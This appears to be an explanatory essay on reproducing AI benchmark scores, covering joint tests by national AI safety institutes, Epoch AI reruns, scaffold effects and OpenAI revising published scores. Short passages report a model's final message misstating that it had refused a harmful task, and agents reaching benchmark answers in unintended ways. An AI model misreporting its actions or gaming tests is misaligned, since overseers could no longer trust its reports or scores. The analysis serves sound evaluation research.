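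All three scores are correct, and debugging wouldn't bring them closer together. A safety tester who wants to know what Llama can do would choose the US figure. Someone comparing Llama with a model that has no specially written prompt would do better with the UK figure. The Network preferred to report the spread of scores across several prompting strategies. If an institute published only "82.7 on SQuAD 2.0", an outsider using a simpler prompt could get a score nine points lower even if neither had made a mistake.

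### What it took to find the fault

To find out why their GSM8K scores differed, the institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and then debugged the code together. Their technical experts met every week, and each team had recorded its settings as it worked.

A shared framework would have made some of this faster. If all three institutes had used Inspect, their logs would have had the same format, the token limits would have been easy to compare, and each team could have run another's task file directly. To find the parsing fault, a person or a second model would still have had to read a correct answer and notice that it had scored zero. The framework would have made little difference for SQuAD 2.0, because the institutes mostly had to discuss which prompt was appropriate.

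The Network's second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, offers some evidence that a shared framework speeds up review. In one half of the exercise, the UK tested Mistral Large, an open model, on the hacking challenges in Cybench and on a benchmark that France had developed. The UK ran both in Inspect at temperature 1 with ten attempts per item, which produced 800 samples for Cybench (40 tasks in two languages) and 130,000 for the French benchmark (13,000 prompts). Other members then analysed the logs with Inspect's tools. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says that agreeing on prompts at the start and using Inspect "sped up review time" compared with the pilot.

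This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The Network gives no times, and it changed the framework and the way it agreed on prompts at the same time. More importantly, the UK ran all of these tests itself, so there were no conflicting scores from different institutes to explain.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who did what in the Network's three published exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from annotating outputs to designing tasks, but they found no record of it running a model. A joint test with nine participants therefore shouldn't count as nine independent checks of a score. Adan and colleagues also distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from control of the computers, funding and model access needed to run it, so being able to rerun a test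 doesn't mean having shaped it.

### Model judges disagree with people

In the other half of the second exercise, Singapore used Moonshot to send harmful requests in ten languages to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, a smaller open model from Google. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people from the participating institutes then checked its verdicts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report how often the human annotators disagreed with the judge:

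| Language | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Farsi | 8.9 |
| French | 8.3 |
| Japanese | 18.9 |
| Korean | 6.7 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6 |
| Telugu | 15.0 |
| the other four | 5 or less |

The judge and human annotators disagreed most often when a response started with a warning and then provided the harmful information anyway. In one example, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model explained what the test would need and recommended a lawyer. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because its detail seemed to encourage the user.

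These disagreements are large compared with the effect the institutes wanted to measure. According to the human labels, safeguards in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. If the Network had relied on the judge alone, it couldn't have known whether a low Japanese score meant weaker safeguards or a judge that was worse at Japanese. Three institutes running the same judge would have had the same problem, even if their scores agreed.

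The human labels aren't perfect either. Some Cantonese prompts tested whether a model would help violate copyright, including that of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotators pointed out that Eliot's works came out of copyright in Canada in 2016, so Canadian law no longer protected them. Annotators in two countries could therefore apply the same rule to the same response and correctly give it different scores.

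Singapore's reported results come from one run per language. It first did three runs in English and two in Japanese, and judged them consistent enough to rely on a single run. Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests, with the same settings but a slightly different inference environment (the hardware and software that run the model). Vij and colleagues still recommend several runs for every language in future.

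The Network published its third exercise in July 2025 to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Its best-practice document followed a year later. This time the institutes tested agents. Singapore again led one half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and ran it in Moonshot. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that people disagreed with one of the two judges about 23% of the time and with the other about 28%, averaged across languages.

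Judging agents seems to be harder, although the comparison with the second exercise is imperfect because the models and tasks had changed. The judge has to follow a sequence of actions, and the agent's final message can be misleading about what it did. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that detected that an agent had started a harmful task but then classified the outcome as an "outright refusal". Both judges tended to be more lenient than people, except in Mandarin Chinese, where they were stricter.

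The sample was also small, with each model attempting 156 tasks once in each language. The larger model passed about 46% on average, which gives a standard error of 4 percentage points for a single language by Miller's formula. Seah and colleagues sensibly advise readers to focus on patterns of behaviour more than on exact figures, since a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

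### Ten attempts at the same task

The UK led the other half of the third exercise, on hacking. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office used Inspect to run two open models, called Model E and Model F, on Cybench's 40 tasks and the 79 easier ones in Intercode, another set of hacking challenges. Each model had ten attempts per task. The institutes first ran the same baseline, with a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then each changed different settings.

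Results on individual tasks varied a lot between attempts. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks (57%) in some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39 (49%). An outsider who ran each task once with identical code could get a different result from the institutes on any of these tasks. The overall success rate varies less because good and bad luck partly cancel out over 79 tasks. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. In theory, going from five attempts to ten should still reduce the error from the model's randomness by about 30%, so five may be too few to detect a small difference.

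As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's success rate barely changed. (UK AISI's summary swaps the two models, but the detailed analysis consistently gives Model E as the one that declined.) Seah and colleagues think two other sampling settings may be responsible. Model F could choose only from the 64 most probable next tokens, and from the smallest group of tokens that together had a 95% probability. Model E had no such restrictions, so a higher temperature gave it many more unlikely tokens to choose from. A second team that copied the temperature but not these two settings could therefore get quite different behaviour.

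In the fraud and leaks half, Korea's institute ran a different model five times at each temperature setting from 0 to 1 and found no significant differences. A temperature effect, or the lack of one, may not carry over to another model or type of task.

Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced hardly any extra successes on Cybench, even though Model E had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. The agent was mostly repeating itself, and with more tokens it did so for longer. In the pilot, by contrast, a short limit could cut off a correct answer. Evaluators have to read the transcripts to know whether the limit cut off a correct answer or only stopped the agent from repeating itself.

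The institutes also used their records to estimate the effect of lower token limits without running the models again. The records showed whether each attempt had succeeded and how many tokens it had used, so the institutes simulated a limit of 1 million tokens by counting only the successes that had used no more than that. The success rates for both models had nearly stopped rising by that point. An outsider with the logs could repeat this calculation for any limit up to the original one, although an agent told of a lower limit might behave differently.

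Small changes to the agents' prompts, or removing one of their tools, had no significant effect in the institutes' statistical analysis, though larger changes to a scaffold can matter a great deal. UK AISI recommends trying out settings on a few representative tasks and choosing the best ones for each model before a full test. This is good advice for elicitation, but outsiders then also need the chosen settings to reproduce the test. Without them, they would have to run their own search and might choose different ones.

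### When everybody has the same bug

The pilot exposed Singapore's fault because the other two institutes had different code. If all three had used the same faulty parser and the same short token limit, they would presumably all have scored about 90% and concluded that they had reproduced each other's result. With a standard error of about 0.8 points, the wrong score would have looked precise. Running the test ten more times would have reduced the random error but not corrected the fault.

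This is an inference from the pilot, since nobody has repeated the pilot with a shared parser. The institutes might also have caught the error by reading transcripts or comparing their score with Meta's, though they would have had less reason to look.

Something similar did happen in the third exercise. Both models failed task 7 of Intercode in all ten of their attempts. In one transcript, the agent tried to download a file but couldn't reach the website. The file opened normally in a web browser, so the sandbox was probably at fault. Every institute that ran the task in the same sandbox should get zero, and their agreement would be very little evidence of what the models can do. In task 79, the instructions called a file `encrypt.txt` when its name was `encrypt.py`, which directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail. The institutes found both faults by reading transcripts. Comparing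 scores wouldn't have exposed them, because every institute had the same tasks.

These two tasks had only a small effect on the overall score. Task 7 accounts for 10 of each model's 790 Intercode attempts, so it can't have lowered either model's score by more than 1.3 points. The total effect of such faults is harder to estimate. A keyword search found signs of sandbox problems in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's, but the agents could often have solved the tasks another way.

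In *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied 57 open-source evaluation frameworks, including Inspect, HELM and the lm-evaluation-harness. They collected 19,638 issues (the bug reports, feature requests and questions that users post on a project's GitHub page) and found that 16,560 of them affected the running of evaluations. They labelled a random sample of 377 by hand and had a language model classify the rest.

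About 8% of the relevant issues, or roughly 1,370, concerned what Zhao and colleagues call algorithmic errors, where the code runs without complaint but gives the wrong result. More than half of these arose in scoring. Missing features (24%) and poor documentation (20%) were much more common, but a user who runs into a missing feature at least knows about it. Some of their examples of wrong scores are:

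- The lm-evaluation-harness gave Llama 3.1 8B nearly perfect scores on every summarisation task in a benchmark called LongBench. A user discovered the bug by comparing the scores with published ones.
- A Hugging Face library used the wrong formula to score how well a model outlines objects in pictures. It didn't penalise marking too large an area, so a model that labelled a whole picture "cat" would get full marks for the cat. A user found the mistake by checking the result against another implementation.
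- The lm-evaluation-harness gave Llama 2 7B a score of 0.615 on TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, with one program for running the model and 0.070 with another.

The first two cases fit the argument well because the software produced plausible results with no error message, and somebody noticed the problem only after comparing the numbers with an outside source. The third shows that two people can use the same framework for the same test and still run different code.

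But the study can't show how often shared code leads to shared errors. Zhao and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and don't report how many of the 1,370 issues were found through a comparison. They counted issues without accounting for how serious each one was. An error that all users of a framework have accepted won't be in the data, because nobody has reported it.

In-house code has bugs too, and outsiders can't find them if the developer keeps the code private. Users could find the first two bugs because the software was open. A popular framework also has many more users who might notice an odd score. Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation that popular projects attract more users, who file more issues. This partly supports the idea that widely used code gets more scrutiny, but many of those issues are feature requests, and the study doesn't show that popular frameworks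 have fewer scoring errors left. An error in a popular framework also affects more people, just as an error in Singapore's first set-up would have affected all three institutes if they had relied on it.

On balance, institutes are probably better off with one shared framework than with three private ones, as long as somebody keeps a second implementation for checking. Zhao and colleagues recommend differential testing, which means running independent versions of a scoring method against each other before releasing it. Testing a parser this way needs no new calls to the model. The institutes could put the outputs they have already recorded through a second parser and read the answers on which the two disagree. This would catch a parser that overlooks "1,200 dollars a year". It wouldn't recover an answer that was never generated because the output hit the token limit, so the institutes would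 also need to check how many outputs stopped at the limit and rerun those with a higher one.

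## Rerunning the scores that developers publish

The three institutes could read each other's code and logs and meet every week. Someone checking a score in a launch announcement usually has only the score, the benchmark's name and perhaps a footnote. GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, is an easy case that shows how well a score can be checked with so little information.

GPQA's creators released their own code with it, but hardly anybody runs that code now. Evaluators rewrite the test for their own framework. These are the prompts and settings of the four code bases in Epoch AI's comparison:

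| Code base | Instruction to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Asks for the correct answer, lists the options, ends with "Let's think step by step" | none | 0 |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Think step by step, then finish with "Answer:" and a letter | depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Question and options first, then a request for the letter; no mention of reasoning | none | 1 |
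| openbench (Groq) | Same as simple-evals, but without the request to think step by step | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Two of the four code bases are OpenAI's own, and they use different prompts and temperatures. Knowing that a score came from simple-evals isn't enough to identify the setup, because that code varies the system message, a standing instruction that the model receives before the question. It sends one system message to GPT-4.1, a much longer one to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none to reasoning models.

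Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, with its reasoning effort set to high. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the implementation the same. Reassuringly, no change produced anything like LLaMA-65B's 15-point loss on MMLU. But with a score near 77% on 198 questions, one run has a standard error of 3 points, so a real two-point drop caused by a prompt would have been indistinguishable from noise.

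### Eight published scores

Epoch AI also took one model from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond score with its own result. In per cent:

| Model | Published | Epoch AI's runs | Epoch AI's standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
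| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven scores are the developers' own.

For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference by its standard error. For GPT-5, this gives 1.2/2.2, or 0.55. A ratio beyond 1.96 in either direction would have been significant at the usual 5% level, but no model's ratio went past 1. Epoch AI concludes that systematic over-estimation seems to be rare.

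This is good news, but the test could only detect gaps of roughly 4 to 6 points, because the standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points. A developer whose true score matched Epoch AI's could have reported a score three points higher and still passed.

The test treats the published score as exact, which makes it too strict, because the developer's runs are noisy too. But it is also too lenient, because Epoch AI's standard error includes variation from the choice of questions, which can't affect a comparison on the same 198 questions.

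The GPT-5 figures give an idea of how lenient. By Miller's formula, a single run at 84.5% has a standard error of 2.6 points. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark, which averages out nearly all the randomness in the model's answers. If it did so for GPT-5, most of the remaining 2.2 points must come from the choice of questions. The randomness of one run is then

$$\sqrt{2.6^2 - 2.2^2} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

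OpenAI's gap of 1.2 points is ordinary by this standard. A gap of 4 points would be nearly three times the expected chance error of a single run, yet it would still have passed Epoch AI's test. A better test would compare the two sides' results question by question, but Epoch AI would need the developers' recorded answers to do that.

In the last column, six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference over all seven is about 1.1 points. If a published score were equally likely to be above or below the independent one, six or more out of seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that developers' scores tend to be higher.

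Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't prove that developers are dishonest. A developer knows which settings suit its model, while Epoch AI, which runs the test in Inspect, gives every model the provider's default temperature and an empty system prompt. Epoch's scorer also gives no credit unless the answer appears as "Answer:" followed by a letter. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model that often failed to use this format, averaged 15% over 16 runs, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Recent models presumably make this mistake much less often, but a few answers lost this way would be enough to put an independent score a point below the developer's. A developer could also gain a point by running the test several times and publishing the best run, and readers couldn't tell from the scores alone which of these had happened.

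Llama 4 Maverick has the largest positive gap in the table, at 2.8 points. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) recalls that Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version, and that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the results had been "fudged". Forlini doesn't say which benchmarks LeCun meant, so his remark may not concern GPQA. The gap equals one standard error in Epoch AI's test, so the test can't show whether Meta inflated its GPQA score.

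Epoch AI acknowledges that its comparison was narrow. It covered one benchmark and only each developer's best model among those Epoch AI had run itself, so the results could be worse or better for smaller models. Epoch AI also considered whether developers had raised their scores by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer, and found no sign of this. The comparison would not detect contamination, which would raise the developer's score and Epoch AI's equally.

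The comparison is decent evidence that developers weren't inflating their flagship models' GPQA scores by five or ten points, but it provides very little evidence about inflation of one or two points.

### Ten points apart

At least one gap on the same benchmark is much bigger. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. The difference is about 20 questions, and chance is not a plausible explanation. The model isn't in the table of eight because Claude Opus 4.1 represents Anthropic there.

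Epoch AI thinks the two sides used different settings. It can't say which setting mattered, because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt or the temperature. The investigation went little further, unlike the one into Singapore's GSM8K score.

Epoch AI publishes its Inspect task, which it describes as extremely close to the code it ran. It also puts the logs of its GPQA runs online, behind a CAPTCHA that keeps out bots so that the questions don't leak into training data. Anyone can look up how Claude answered each question and whether the scorer rejected a right answer because of its format. To find the 20 questions that make up the gap, they would also need the same records from Anthropic, which aren't public.

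This happened two years ago, but developers still don't always publish their settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports 96.0% on GPQA Diamond without giving the prompt, the temperature or the number of runs. The omission probably doesn't matter much any more. The six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a range of about seven questions, so GPQA no longer separates them well. Developers now lead with harder tests in which the model works as an agent.

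### GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives an agent 66 command-line tasks in areas such as software, science and security, and checks the results with automatic tests. According to Terminal-Bench, each task has an eight-hour time limit, which the best models rarely or never reach. The benchmark runs on Harbor, a framework built for agents, and the command for running it includes the exact version of the task set. The HellaSwag example in Inspect's documentation did not specify a dataset version.

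Evaluators can use the version number to decide what to redo. When the first number changes, the tasks or the agents' environment have changed, and evaluators need to run everything again. When the second number changes, only the scoring is different, so they can regrade saved outputs. If only the third number changes, old scores are still valid.

Readers who ignore a benchmark's version number can badly misread its scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Across 19 agents, scores were up to 12 points higher on the repaired version, 2.1. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. An outsider who got 80% on version 2.1 and found a published score of 70% on version 2.0 might suspect that the models were different, when only the tasks had changed.

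OpenAI reports a score of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on version 4.0. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, got 59.1%. The 1.2-point gap is equivalent to less than one of the 66 tasks. The independent score is higher, so there is no sign that OpenAI inflated its score.

Artificial Analysis describes its set-up in much more detail than OpenAI does. It ran all 66 tasks three times at Astra's "max" effort setting and averaged the results. The general rules in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* set a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another, and allow the longest output the model supports and up to 30 retries of a failed call. OpenAI says that it ran its models in its research environment or through its public interface, and that scores are "the maximum at any effort". It doesn't say which agent it used or how many runs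 it did for this test.

OpenAI probably averaged at least five runs to get 57.9%, unless it left out some tasks. A single run can't produce that score, because 38 successes out of 66 is 57.6% and 39 is 59.1%. The smallest number of complete runs whose average rounds to 57.9% is five, with 191 successes in 330 attempts.

Reporting "the maximum at any effort" can inflate a score more than it might seem. Suppose a model has five effort settings that are all equally good, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will then be about 2.3 points too high on average, purely by chance. Usually the settings aren't equally good and the highest effort really is the best, but in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Astra's best score, 89.9%, comes from the "high" setting, not "max".

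There is also a public leaderboard. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reproduces it with error margins, which reflect variation between runs (Snorkel AI doesn't specify whether they are standard errors or wider intervals). These are the scores for four models, in per cent:

| Model | OpenAI | Leaderboard | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 58.2 ± 2.8 | 59.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 ± 3.8 | 52.0 |
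| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6 | 53.9 ± 3.2 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3 | 37.3 ± 3.8 | 39.9 |

Astra comes first in all three columns, but its lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is 2.1 points in OpenAI's table, 0.3 on the leaderboard and 7.1 at Artificial Analysis. Depending on the source, a reader could call this a tie or a clear win. Artificial Analysis scores both OpenAI models higher than the leaderboard does and both Claude models about 5 or 6 points lower. The choice of agent may explain some of this, since the leaderboard ran the Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code. Refusals may also contribute, because Artificial Analysis lets a fallback model take over when Fable 5.1 declines a task. Its 52.0% therefore isn't purely a score for Fable.

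The first two columns agree closely, but they may not be independent. GPT-5.6 Sol has exactly the same score in both, and so do two models that aren't in the table above, Claude Fable 5 (44.5%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (19.1%). Three matches to the decimal are unlikely if OpenAI ran its own tests. Forlini reports that developers' scores for rival models usually come from published leaderboards, and OpenAI may have taken Sol's score from one too. Astra's two scores could also share an origin even though they differ, because with five attempts per task, 57.9% and 58.2% are only one success apart. If both columns come from the same runs, they are one piece of evidence, and the only other is Artificial Analysis's result.

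Artificial Analysis can't always reproduce its own score exactly, either. In a separate test with Astra running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it got 56%, compared with 59% in its main test (Artificial Analysis, 2026). With three attempts per task, this gap could come from the agent, chance or both.

The leaderboard's funding isn't fully independent of the developers. Terminal-Bench discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic and three other organisations gave grants to support the leaderboard's runs. There is no sign that the grants affected any score, and tests that can cost thousands of dollars per model need funding.

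### Whose run is in the table?

An older version of the same benchmark shows what happens when a developer mixes its own runs with other people's. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) plots the scores that OpenAI reported for its own models and their rivals, next to Anthropic's scores for the Claude models. The official leaderboard from Terminal-Bench has results for two of the same models, each in its developer's own agent. In per cent:

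| Source of the scores | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's comparison | 88.0 | 78.9 | 9.1 |
| Each developer's score for its own model | 88.0 | 82.7 | 5.3 |
| Leaderboard | 83.4 ± 2.2 | 78.9 ± 2.5 | 4.5 |

OpenAI reports 88.0% for GPT-5.5, which is 4.6 points above the leaderboard's score, and 78.9% for Claude, which matches the leaderboard. Anthropic's own score for Opus 4.8 is also above the leaderboard's, by 3.8 points. These differences largely cancel out if a reader compares the scores that each developer reports for its own model. They don't cancel out in OpenAI's comparison, where only the GPT-5.5 score is higher than the leaderboard's, so GPT-5.5's lead over Claude roughly doubles, from 4.5 to 9.1 points.

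The 9-point lead would be misleading even if a rerun of GPT-5.5 confirmed the 88.0%. OpenAI may have had a better set-up for GPT-5.5 and no better source for Claude's score than the public leaderboard.

Independent testers also report lower scores than OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the gap is smaller. OpenAI reports 88.8%, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists 85.77%. Vals AI used Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own agent, and GPT-5.5 also scored lower with Terminus 2 than with Codex on the leaderboard. The 3-point gap may therefore be due more to the agent than to OpenAI's reporting. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis also report slightly different scores for Astra, 87.27% and 89.9% respectively.

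Developers' own scores are usually a little higher than other people's, by about a point on GPQA, a simple question-and-answer test, and by 3 to 5 points in these three agent comparisons. Astra on version 4.0 is an exception. These are the few cases where both scores happened to be public, not a random sample, so it would be unwise to subtract four points from every developer's score.

Developers sometimes rerun a rival's model. OpenAI did this for the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical conversations, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. It used one procedure for all of them, which allows a better comparison than copying scores from different sources, but it also means that a competitor controlled both the settings and the grader.

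### Scores that change after publication

Before rerunning a published score, an outsider has to know which one was published. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI put its GPT-6 Astra announcement online, took it down and published it again with different numbers. Forlini, who covers AI for the magazine *Fortune*, compared archived copies of the page:

- Astra's rate of false statements on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.
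- Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, fell from 87.8% to 78% and was back up to 83% a day later. OpenAI's table later had 87.8% again.
- GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a new hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI later restored the 5.5%, with a footnote that blames it on the test's limit of 300 turns.
- Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%, which is the Terminal-Bench figure.

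Some of the changes made Astra look better and others helped its rivals. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each gained one to two points on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates.

This explanation is believable, but it is a strange reason for the last change on the list. With 330 attempts, one extra success would add 0.3 points, so a single changed result can't explain a gain of 0.2. OpenAI may have added runs or counted the tasks differently. The gain is also far smaller than the noise that OpenAI describes.

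The hallucination benchmark is harder to judge. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that the technical documentation for Astra doesn't give the number of test items. With 100 items, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of 2 points, and a second run could easily give 2%. With 2,000 items, the standard error would be 0.4 points, and a drop to 2% would need an explanation other than chance. Since the benchmark is internal, nobody outside can rerun it.

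Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that he wasn't surprised by last-minute changes, because the model and the test settings often shift in the final days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

Anthropic corrected two scores in the changelog of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved check found three more questions on which the model had reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic marked those answers wrong without rerunning the test. For a version with several agents, the check flagged 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran these questions, and the agents still solved eight, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Readers can check from these figures that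 each correction removed three right answers and 0.24 percentage points, which is consistent with a test of about 1,250 questions.

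## One model, several scaffolds: SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-3

The choice of agent may explain some of the gaps between published Terminal-Bench scores, but those scores also came from different testers. To isolate a scaffold's effect, an evaluator has to change only the scaffold and keep the model and tasks the same. Epoch AI has made such comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has made one on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, where a different scaffold raised the same model's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

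### What a scaffold does

On its own, a language model only turns text into text. A scaffold lets the model act by giving it instructions, tools, and a record of earlier steps. The scaffold also sets rules for retrying after a failure and limits on tokens and time.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems, mostly bugs, from 12 open-source Python projects. In one, Django, a framework for building websites, searched its database for a user even when nobody had given a username. Django's programmers fixed the bug with a short check that skips the search if the username or password is missing. For each problem, the model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to score its work. According to OpenAI, some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the others check that everything else still works.

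Suppose the model works in a bare command-line loop. The scaffold sends it the bug report and a short instruction, and the model replies with a command that searches the code for "authenticate". The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back. The model then prints the right file, edits it with another command, perhaps runs some of Django's tests, and submits its work. The loop doesn't warn the model if an edit leaves a line badly indented, so the model will find the mistake only if it runs the code again.

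Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, would give the same model much longer instructions. It has separate tools for searching, reading and editing files, lets the model keep a to-do list, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. For a bug this small, the model would probably make the same change in either scaffold. The extra help should matter more when the model has to search dozens of files or recover from a bad edit.

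Other scaffolds are in between. SWE-Agent, for example, shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and checks each edit for errors. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, says these tools work better than ordinary shell commands.

Some scaffolds write several solutions and submit the one that looks best. If a model has a 60% chance of fixing a bug, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The scaffold can't see the hidden tests, so it will sometimes submit the wrong attempt, but the score can still be well above 60%. Brand and Denain recommend looking at the single-attempt score because it is closer to what people get when they use a coding product.

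The record of earlier steps can become expensive. The scaffold normally sends the model the whole conversation again at every step, so if each step adds *k* tokens, the model will have read this many after *n* steps:

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model receives the full history every time, it will have processed about 5 million tokens after 100 steps, although only 100,000 are new. A scaffold therefore has to stop the agent at some point, or drop or summarise old material. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes generous limits. The agent can use 2 million tokens of fresh input and output, plus 20 million tokens of repeated input that the provider has stored, and the scaffold reminds it of its remaining budget after every turn. Epoch AI has seen agents reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop.

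### Up to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, and moved the score of Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. The comparison covers three scaffolds, with scores from roughly 55% to 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Epoch AI's own runs use 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems. With that many problems, a score near 65% has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

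Brand and Denain give some older examples, in per cent:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 62.3 (no custom scaffold) | 70.2 (custom scaffold) | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23 (SWE-Agent) | 33.2 (Agentless) | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33 (Epoch AI's scaffold, with SWE-Agent's tools) | 57.6 (Agentless) | 24.6 |

The last gap is the largest but the least certain, because Epoch AI measured the lower score and DeepSeek reported the higher one. Brand and Denain also noticed that some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch AI's scaffold, which ended the attempt. They don't say whether R1 was one of them. If it was, part of the 25-point gap reflects R1's trouble with those tools and not its ability to fix bugs. A model trained on one scaffold can easily do worse in another.

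This makes it hard to design a scaffold that is neutral between models. Epoch AI's current scaffold is a simple loop with a command line, a file editor like the one Anthropic's models use, and a patch tool like the one OpenAI's models use. Epoch AI chose these tools because they have public specifications and other developers often adopt them too. The choice is sensible, but a model from a third company may still have had less practice with these tools than Claude or GPT.

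On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, sandbox and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It labelled the new set-up version 2.0.0, reran the most important models and removed older results from its default chart. Epoch AI used Inspect before and after the upgrade, so an outsider can't tell the two versions apart by the framework's name.

Developers don't all run the same number of problems. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure issues, and it also used 477 for GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. A model that solves 334 of 477 problems scores 70.0%, but on all 500 it could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its machines, and at least one model had already solved 11 of them on the benchmark's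 public leaderboard, so they aren't unusually hard. Without those 16, GPT-5 Mini's leaderboard score would be 59.8% instead of 59.9%.

### Faults in the benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of the best models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and Epoch AI now rates it "Flawed". OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems (about 82), or 16% of the whole benchmark. In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

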